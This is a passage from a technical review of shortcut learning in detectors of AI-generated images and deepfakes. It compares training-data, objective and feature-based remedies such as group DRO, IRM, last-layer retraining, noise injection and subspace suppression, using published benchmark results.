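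Adding more autoencoders of the same kind did not help. Chen and colleagues trained DDA with four related autoencoders, one at a time, and its average accuracy was between 89.1% and 90.6%. With three of them together, accuracy was 89.3%. They conclude that these autoencoders leave similar traces, so the extra copies contained little new information. Training on copies from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 autoencoder gave only 79.6%.

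### Training on two kinds of reconstruction

Li and colleagues used a less similar source for the second set of copies. They shrank each photograph to a quarter of its width and height, then enlarged it with SRGAN, a GAN that generates plausible fine detail. They also copied the same photographs with an autoencoder. Classifiers learned different traces from each kind of copy, and autoencoder copies worked better for images from diffusion models, while SRGAN copies worked better for images from GANs.

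Training one network on both kinds of copy did not combine their strengths. The researchers attribute this to conflict between the two tasks. To measure the conflict, they calculated the cosine between the changes that each kind of copy would make to the network's weights. The cosine is 1 if the changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. It averaged 0.015 over 50 batches and was negative in 14 of them. The two tasks therefore seem mostly unrelated, with occasional conflict.

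To avoid interference, they trained a separate network, or expert, on each kind of copy and then froze both. A small third network takes the experts' internal signals at six depths as input and learns how much weight to give each expert for each image. On a benchmark of GANs and diffusion models, the autoencoder expert alone had an average accuracy of 91.0% and the SRGAN expert 88.3%. Averaging the experts' final features gave 91.3%, and the learned combination gave 94.6%.

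Those figures are for DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. The next table compares the combined detector with DDA on both networks.

| Detector | Network | GANs | Diffusion models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | DINOv2 | 72.5% | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Combined experts | DINOv2 | 89.8% | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| DDA | DINOv3 | 89.2% | 92.5% | 90.9% |
| Combined experts | DINOv3 | 94.1% | 95.1% | 94.6% |

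With DINOv2, combining the experts raised the average by 9.7 points. Switching DDA to the newer DINOv3 network raised the average by 9.6 points without SRGAN copies, so DDA's weakness on GANs came partly from its network, not only from its narrow training data. Combining the experts still added 3.7 points with DINOv3.

They did not help everywhere. With DINOv2, the detection rate for fully generated FLUX images fell from 89.9% with DDA to 72.1%. Accuracy on locally edited images rose from 71.6% to 87.6%, but much of that improvement could be because the training data also included photographs with synthetic regions pasted into them.

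### Training on thousands of generators

Another way to keep a detector from depending on one generator's traces is to train it on images from many generators. *Community Forensics* (Park and Owens, 2024) collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators. Of these, 4,763 were text-to-image models from the sharing platform Hugging Face, many of them modified versions of Stable Diffusion. A program downloaded each model and made about 400 images with it. The dataset also includes images from GANs, commercial systems, and diffusion models that work directly on pixels.

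To isolate the effect of variety, they kept the number of training images fixed and changed only the number of latent diffusion models that produced them. Detection improved as the number of models grew, especially on types of generator missing from the training data, such as GANs and pixel-based diffusion models. Adding other architectures to the training set improved the results further.

This differs from Chen and colleagues' result with several autoencoders. One likely reason is that the community's models differed in many ways besides their decoders, including architecture, image processing and subject matter.

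Training on fakes from many generators helps because it makes each generator's unique traces less predictive. If all the fakes come from one generator, a trace unique to it appears in every fake. If they come equally from 1,000 generators, the same trace appears in only 0.1% of fakes, so a network detects more fakes by learning traces that many generators share. Training on aligned pairs made with one decoder does not favor shared traces in this way.

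Training on fakes from many generators does not remove a difference that all the fakes share. Park and Owens saved nearly all their generated images as PNGs to avoid compression traces, but kept real images in their original formats where possible. The real images came from collections such as ImageNet, which consists mostly of JPEGs. Without suitable augmentation, a detector could therefore use file format to recognise fakes from thousands of generators.

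Guillaro and colleagues compared the two approaches on a smaller scale. They trained B-Free's network on a larger public dataset, with about 8 million fakes that four generators made from captions of real images. The network's average AUC was 0.990, the same as with B-Free's own aligned data, but its balanced accuracy was 87.5% instead of 95.2%. It therefore ranked fakes above photographs equally well with either dataset, but its scores fell on the right side of the threshold more often with the aligned data. The two datasets also used different photographs, so alignment may not explain the whole difference.

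Neither approach can guarantee that a detector has no shortcuts. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* that correcting known biases leaves unknown ones in place, and that no training set can include every future generator. As evidence, they cite a detector trained without their method, whose training loss fell to about 0.2 within roughly 100 steps. They take this as a sign that it had found a shortcut, but the loss could fall just as quickly if the detector had learned a conspicuous, genuine trace of image generation.

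Collecting generated images also works for systems that cannot provide autoencoder pairs. A diffusion model that works directly on pixels has no autoencoder, and a company that offers its generator only through a website may keep the autoencoder private. A developer can still collect images from such systems and match their format and size to those of photographs, but can use captions to match the content only approximately.

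## Removing shortcuts by changing the training objective or the features

When developers cannot match their real and fake files, they can change the training objective or the features the classifier uses. This can happen because they have to work with an existing dataset, or because the cue is part of the content, like the drain on a chest X-ray.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

In the earlier collection of 1,000 photographs and 1,000 fakes, the label and the file format together define four groups:

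| Group | Files | Files that "JPEG means real" classifies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Real JPEGs | 950 | 950 |
| Real PNGs | 50 | 0 |
| Fake PNGs | 950 | 950 |
| Fake JPEGs | 50 | 0 |

The rule classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 files correctly, so its average accuracy is 95%. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it does worst, is 0%.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all files, and the 100 exceptions make up only 5% of them. Suppose the network could also learn a rule based on generation traces that is right for 85% of the files in every group. The format rule gives its answers a probability of 95%, and the trace rule gives its answers 85%. The loss for a file is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

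| Rule | Average loss | Largest group loss | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File format | 0.20 | 3.00 | 95% | 0% |
| Generation traces | 0.42 | 0.42 | 85% | 85% |

Ordinary training favours the format rule because its average loss is lower. Training that minimises the largest group loss favours the trace rule.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) puts this second objective into practice. It looks for the network weights θ that minimise

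max over groups g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. A common version works as follows:

1. Give every group the same importance.
2. Calculate each group's loss.
3. Multiply each group's importance by exp(η × its loss), where η is a small step size, then rescale the values to add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the sum of the group losses, weighted by importance, and return to step 2.

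If η is 0.1 and the losses stay at their values under the format rule, then after ten rounds each group of exceptions has 47.5% of the total importance and each large group has 2.5%, exactly the reverse of their shares of the data. The method requires a label for the shortcut's value, here the file format, on every training and validation file.

In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues showed that group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the exceptions. Every group's training loss then approaches zero, which leaves little to rebalance, but the network still fails on new exceptions. They therefore combined group DRO with early stopping or a strong penalty on large network weights, which raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task. They also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. In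 the example, this addition is about 4.4 times as large for a group of 50 as for a group of 950.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares environments, such as hospitals or image collections, and looks for features on which the same classifier is the best possible in all of them.

Suppose the file format agrees with the label for 95% of the files in one collection and 80% in another. From format alone, the best estimate of the probability that a JPEG is real is 95% in the first collection and 80% in the second, so no single classifier based on format is optimal in both. A single classifier could be optimal in both if it relied only on a generation trace that is right 85% of the time in each.

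Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical approximation in 2019. It minimises the sum, over all environments, of

L + λ × (slope of L)²,

where L is the loss in that environment and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope measures how the loss would change if one multiplied all the network's outputs by a slightly larger or smaller number. It is zero when such rescaling cannot improve the predictions.

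"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method, IRM, on the coloured-digit task that Pezeshki and colleagues later used to study gradient starvation. Ordinary training reached 17.1% test accuracy and IRM reached 66.9%, close to the 75% possible from shape alone.

To use IRM, researchers must know which environment each training file came from, but they don't have to identify the shortcut. The environments must also differ in how well the shortcut predicts the label. If the format correctly predicted the label for 95% of files in both collections, IRM would treat the format as invariant.

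In 2020, Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that, for a linear classifier in their model, invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail unless there are more training environments than dimensions of shortcut features. They also constructed a nonlinear classifier that nearly satisfies IRM's objective but behaves like an ordinarily trained one on almost all test data that differ enough from the training data.

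The same year, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many training methods, including IRM and group DRO, on seven datasets. With equally careful tuning, none beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. Most of the datasets tested a change of style or place, such as from photographs to sketches, so the comparison does not rule out larger gains against a strong, labelled shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings before seeing the test data.

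### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

In last-layer retraining, a developer first trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only the final layer on a set with equal numbers of files from every group. In the example, the largest such set without repeated files has 50 from each group. The developer needs to know the shortcut's value only for the files in this set and any files used to choose settings.

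Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed the method in 2022 and called it deep feature reweighting. They argued that the earlier layers still extract the useful feature, but the final layer gives the shortcut too much weight. Tsoy and Konstantinov later found that the useful feature is lost mainly in the final layer, which supports this argument. Kirichenko and colleagues recommended using files that the network has not seen, because a network learns little from a file it has memorised.

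Group DRO and last-layer retraining both work well on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on misleading backgrounds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) lists published worst-group accuracies of 91.4% for group DRO and 92.1% for last-layer retraining. In the paper's own experiments, ordinary training with balanced classes reached 81.2%.

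### When exceptions are scarce

In a 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested group DRO and last-layer retraining under much harder conditions, on five image datasets: coloured squares, smiling faces with watermarks, blond and non-blond faces, tissue samples from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles. The first four each came in two versions, with 800 training and 200 validation images. Each rare group had only 8 training and 2 validation images. The follicle dataset kept its natural imbalance.

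The researchers compared these methods with three that use explanations of what the classifier has learned:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut. It then sets every image to the same value along that direction, so that later layers cannot use it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction but leaves the features in place. During further training, it penalises the network if moving along the direction changes its output.
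- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label, which adds to the rare groups.

The first two methods need labels for the shortcut. CFKD needs a teacher instead, ideally a human expert. The table averages the test results over all nine versions. The methods that need shortcut labels were given correct ones. Average group accuracy counts all four groups equally.

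| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Versions on which it had the best average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | 0 |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 |

On most datasets, the balanced set used for last-layer retraining contained only 32 images, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so the loss was too small to change the final layer much. Retraining worked better on the follicles, where the set contained 372 images and initial accuracy was 81.6%. It raised average group accuracy there from 72.5% to 82.7%.

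CFKD failed on one version of the tissue dataset, where average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The edited images looked plausible, and the researchers could not find the cause without specialist knowledge of tissue.

Choosing settings was a problem for several methods. If a rare group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On one version of the blond-hair task, P-ClArC worked best at the network's sixth layer, but the first layer did better on the validation images. RR-ClArC was especially sensitive to its settings. When the researchers replaced the true shortcut labels for the follicles with labels from grouped heat maps, its average group accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network.

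The ranking partly reflects the design of the comparison. Last-layer retraining should use images that the network has not seen, but the researchers reused images it had seen because separate ones would have given this method an advantage over the others. They applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start. For CFKD, they replaced the human teacher with a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD indirect access to information that the other methods lacked. Bender also led the development of CFKD. The study is good evidence that last-layer retraining and group DRO perform poorly when the data contain only a handful of exceptions to the shortcut, but weaker evidence that CFKD would keep its lead with a human teacher.

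### Shortcuts that nobody has labelled

Fazla and Hashemi select training examples without any labels for the shortcut. Their method assumes that a network learns the shortcut before the intended feature, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Train a first network and, after each pass through the data, give more weight to the examples it finds easiest. This encourages it to specialise in the shortcut.
2. Freeze the first network and train a second one with the logarithm of the first network's probabilities added to its outputs. The second network then has little reason to learn what the first already predicts.
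3. Average each example's loss over the training of each network. This gives one score for how hard the shortcut is to use and another for how hard the intended feature is to learn.
4. Start a small training set with examples that the first network found hard, fill any remaining places with examples of varied difficulty for the second, and train a new network on this set in the ordinary way.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, coloured digits and two sets of photographs with misleading backgrounds.

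| Dataset | Ordinary training on all data | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Ordinary training on the selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars | 66.0% | 71.3% | 77.5% | 84.3% |

The results for group DRO and last-layer retraining on the first two datasets come from earlier papers, whose training conditions may have differed. The gain also came with a drop in average accuracy on Waterbirds, from 98.0% to 92.8%.

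The method fails if the intended feature is easier to learn than the shortcut, because the first network then specialises in the intended feature. In a fake-image dataset, for example, an obvious decoder trace might be easier to learn than a faint difference in compression. The method also needs examples that break the shortcut's link to the label. If every photograph is a JPEG and every fake is a PNG, no subset of the data can separate format from authenticity.

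Training on a subset with a weaker shortcut may not produce a better classifier. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of scoring examples and five ways of selecting them on ten datasets. Choosing difficult examples sometimes reduced the correlation between shortcut and label, but did not reliably make the classifier more robust. With very small subsets, average accuracy could stay high while worst-group accuracy fell, so a developer who checked only the average would miss the drop.

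### A linear classifier on frozen features

Some methods are designed specifically for detectors. In 2023, Utkarsh Ojha and colleagues proposed leaving a general-purpose image network unchanged so that it could not adapt to one generator's traces. To build the detector called UnivFD in the earlier comparisons, they passed real photographs and ProGAN images through CLIP and trained only a linear classifier on its output. UnivFD was about 26 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier detector on diffusion and autoregressive generators missing from the training data.

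The approach assumes that the frozen features contain evidence of generation and that the classifier will use it rather than any shortcut. Ramos and colleagues found that CLIP's features also contain information about JPEG settings, so a linear classifier can still rely on a difference in compression. If CLIP has discarded a faint generation trace, the classifier cannot recover it.

In a 2025 study of noise, Li and colleagues retrained UnivFD on photographs and autoencoder copies. The retrained model averaged 88.0% accuracy on a benchmark of mostly older generators, 64.4% on a broader one with newer generators and face swaps, and 56.1% on images from three collections made under less controlled conditions. Adapting CLIP slightly instead of freezing it raised average accuracy across five benchmarks from about 65% to only 66.8%. Adapting a newer network, Perception Encoder, gave 88.3%, so the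 choice of network mattered more than whether it was frozen.

More recent work tends to adapt a pretrained network only briefly. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* adds a small set of trainable weights to DINOv3, trains for one pass through the data, and keeps the version with the best AUC on Chameleon, a separate image collection. This worked better than freezing the network or keeping the final version, and the detector's AUC averaged 0.974 over 14 unfamiliar generators. The method relies on the separate collection not sharing a shortcut with the training data. Chameleon is a risky choice because the width of nearly every image reveals its label, and resizing can leave traces of that width.

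### Ignoring features of real images

Anirudh Sundara Rajan and Yong Jae Lee argued in 2025 that a detector should classify an image as fake only if it finds traces of a generator. Ordinary detectors also learn features of the real training images, such as JPEG compression, and treat them as evidence that an image is real.

Their method retrains the last layer and allows no negative weights. The features that enter this layer can't be negative either, so no feature can lower the fake score. Suppose a detector starts from a score of −2, adds 4 for a decoder trace, subtracts 3 for JPEG compression, and labels an image fake if its score is positive. An uncompressed fake scores 2, but saving it as a JPEG lowers the score to −1. If the compression feature's weight can't be negative, the compressed fake still scores at least 2, as long as its decoder trace survives.

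Sundara Rajan and Lee found that their detectors relied less on spurious cues and were more robust to later processing. The detectors were also better at detecting inpainted photographs, which makes sense because the authentic background could no longer offset the evidence in the edited region.

The method assumes that the remaining positive features come from generation. If a dataset's fakes are more heavily compressed than its photographs, compression traces raise the fake score, so the restriction does not remove them. The method also makes "real" the default answer. In the example, a fake from an unfamiliar decoder that leaves none of the known traces scores −2, the same as a photograph.

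### Training with added noise

Li and colleagues tried to disrupt shortcuts by making small random changes to a detector's features during training. They argue that shortcuts are brittle, so these changes should interfere with them more than with stable evidence that the content was generated.

In their main method, PiND, a small network chooses the average and spread of the noise for each image. It receives the image's features and a text representation of the correct label, "A real photo" or "A fake photo". One classifier learns from the original features and a second from the noisy ones. The training loss is

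loss on original features + 0.2 × loss on noisy features.

At test time, the detector uses only the original features and the first classifier. The table shows average accuracy with Perception Encoder on five benchmarks, three of which consist of images collected online.

| Benchmark | No noise | Random noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGCDetect | 95.6% | 96.4% | 97.4% |
| AIGIBench | 85.7% | 87.5% | 91.2% |
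| Chameleon | 77.5% | 83.7% | 92.4% |
| SynthWildX | 91.0% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| WildRF | 91.6% | 91.6% | 97.5% |
| Average | 88.3% | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Learned noise helped some image networks more than others, raising the average by 12.1 points for a smaller version of Perception Encoder but only 2.9 for CLIP. Raising the weight of the noisy loss from 0.2 to 1 lowered the average to 85.1%, worse than training without noise.

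The assumption that shortcuts are more fragile than useful evidence may not hold. A difference in file format can produce a strong, consistent signal, while a generation trace may be faint, so noise could hide the trace first. When Li, Gai and Zhang added noise to images of coloured digits, classifiers relied more on the shortcut. They did not add noise to a network's features, but their result shows that noise does not always reduce reliance on shortcuts.

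The learned noise also depends on the correct label, so the second classifier could infer that label from the noise. This makes the reason for the improvement less clear, although it does not invalidate the test scores, since the detector receives no noise or labels at test time. The experiments show that PiND detects unfamiliar fakes better, but they do not identify a shortcut that it stopped using.

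### Damping the directions that separate forgery methods

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, target features that reveal which program made a fake, reasoning that these are unlikely to help detect fakes from new programs. Their method, Shortcut Subspace Suppression, first trains a linear classifier to identify the program from the detector's features. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that contribute most to this classifier.

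The researchers use these directions in two ways. During training, they weaken the part of each update that lies along them. If g is the update signal for the features and P selects its part along the chosen directions, the new signal is

g − α × Pg.

With α = 0.7, only 30% of that part remains. The second approach is applied to a detector that has already been trained. It finds internal units that both strongly affect the real-or-fake decision and respond to the forgery method, then reduces their activity or switches them off.

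They trained detectors on one broad type of manipulation and tested them on others. The table gives the AUC of detectors trained on face reenactment, which transfers one person's expressions to another's face.

| Network | Synthetic faces: unchanged | Damped in training | Damped at test | Edited faces: unchanged | Damped in training | Damped at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.677 | 0.761 | 0.837 | 0.377 | 0.674 | 0.907 |
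| ResNet-50 | 0.677 | 0.760 | 0.700 | 0.403 | 0.605 | 0.406 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.599 | 0.629 | 0.627 | 0.718 | 0.746 | 0.717 |
| CLIP | 0.715 | 0.724 | 0.717 | 0.671 | 0.699 | 0.687 |

Damping during training helped in all eight comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Damping at test time raised Xception's AUC on edited faces from 0.377 to 0.907, but changed the other networks' AUC by less than 0.02. Using both approaches on Xception gave 0.764, well below damping at test time alone. The researchers suggest that the two together suppress too much.

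### Do those directions also carry evidence of a fake?

A direction that separates two generators can also separate both of them from real images. Two simple cases show when removing that direction is safe. In each case, images have two features, and both are 0 for real images.

| Case | Generator A | Generator B | A after removal | B after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each generator leaves its own trace | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
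| Both leave the same trace at different strengths | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the first case, removing the difference between generators A and B leaves a common signal that still separates their images from real ones. In the second, the generators differ along the only direction that reveals a fake, so removing the difference makes images from both look real. The second case is plausible for decoders that leave spectral peaks at the same frequencies but with different heights.

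The effect of removing the direction that separates the generators depends on its angle to the direction that separates fakes from real images. At 90 degrees, the removal leaves all of the separation between real and fake. At 60 degrees it leaves about 87%, at 30 degrees half, and at 0 degrees none. P-ClArC has the same weakness, and Delzer and Bender note that the useful and shortcut directions may overlap, especially when a small dataset gives a poor estimate of either.

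Wang and colleagues' results show that the directions they suppress carry evidence of fakes. A detector that used only these directions kept most of its ability to separate real from fake images on the manipulation type it had trained on, but did much worse on other types. A map of the remaining features still separated real and fake images, as in the first case above. Such maps can distort distances, so an AUC for the remaining features on unfamiliar methods would be stronger evidence.

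The directions that carry shortcuts also seem to carry some useful evidence. In a test on unfamiliar synthetic faces, suppressing two or three directions worked best, and performance declined with four or more. The researchers say that suppressing too many can remove evidence shared by different forgery methods. They compared these settings on a test that also appears in their main results. If they used that test to choose the number of directions, the reported gains may be somewhat too high, and a developer without examples of future fakes could not choose the number the same way.

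In *Generalizable Deepfake Detection Based on Forgery-aware Layer Masking and Multi-artifact Subspace Decomposition*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and keep evidence from different forgery methods. They split the weights of selected layers in a pretrained network into a main part, which they freeze, and several smaller parts, which they train. A penalty discourages the smaller parts from overlapping, so that each can learn different traces. They update only the layers whose training signals are most consistent from batch to batch.

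Zhang and colleagues' detector reached an AUC of 0.893 on single frames and 0.930 on whole videos from unfamiliar datasets. These results show that a detector can work on new datasets without suppressing the differences between forgery methods, though they can't be compared directly with those of Wang and colleagues, who used different tests. The approach depends on an unfamiliar fake containing at least one of the traces the detector has learned, or something similar, so it can fail when a new generator leaves none of them.
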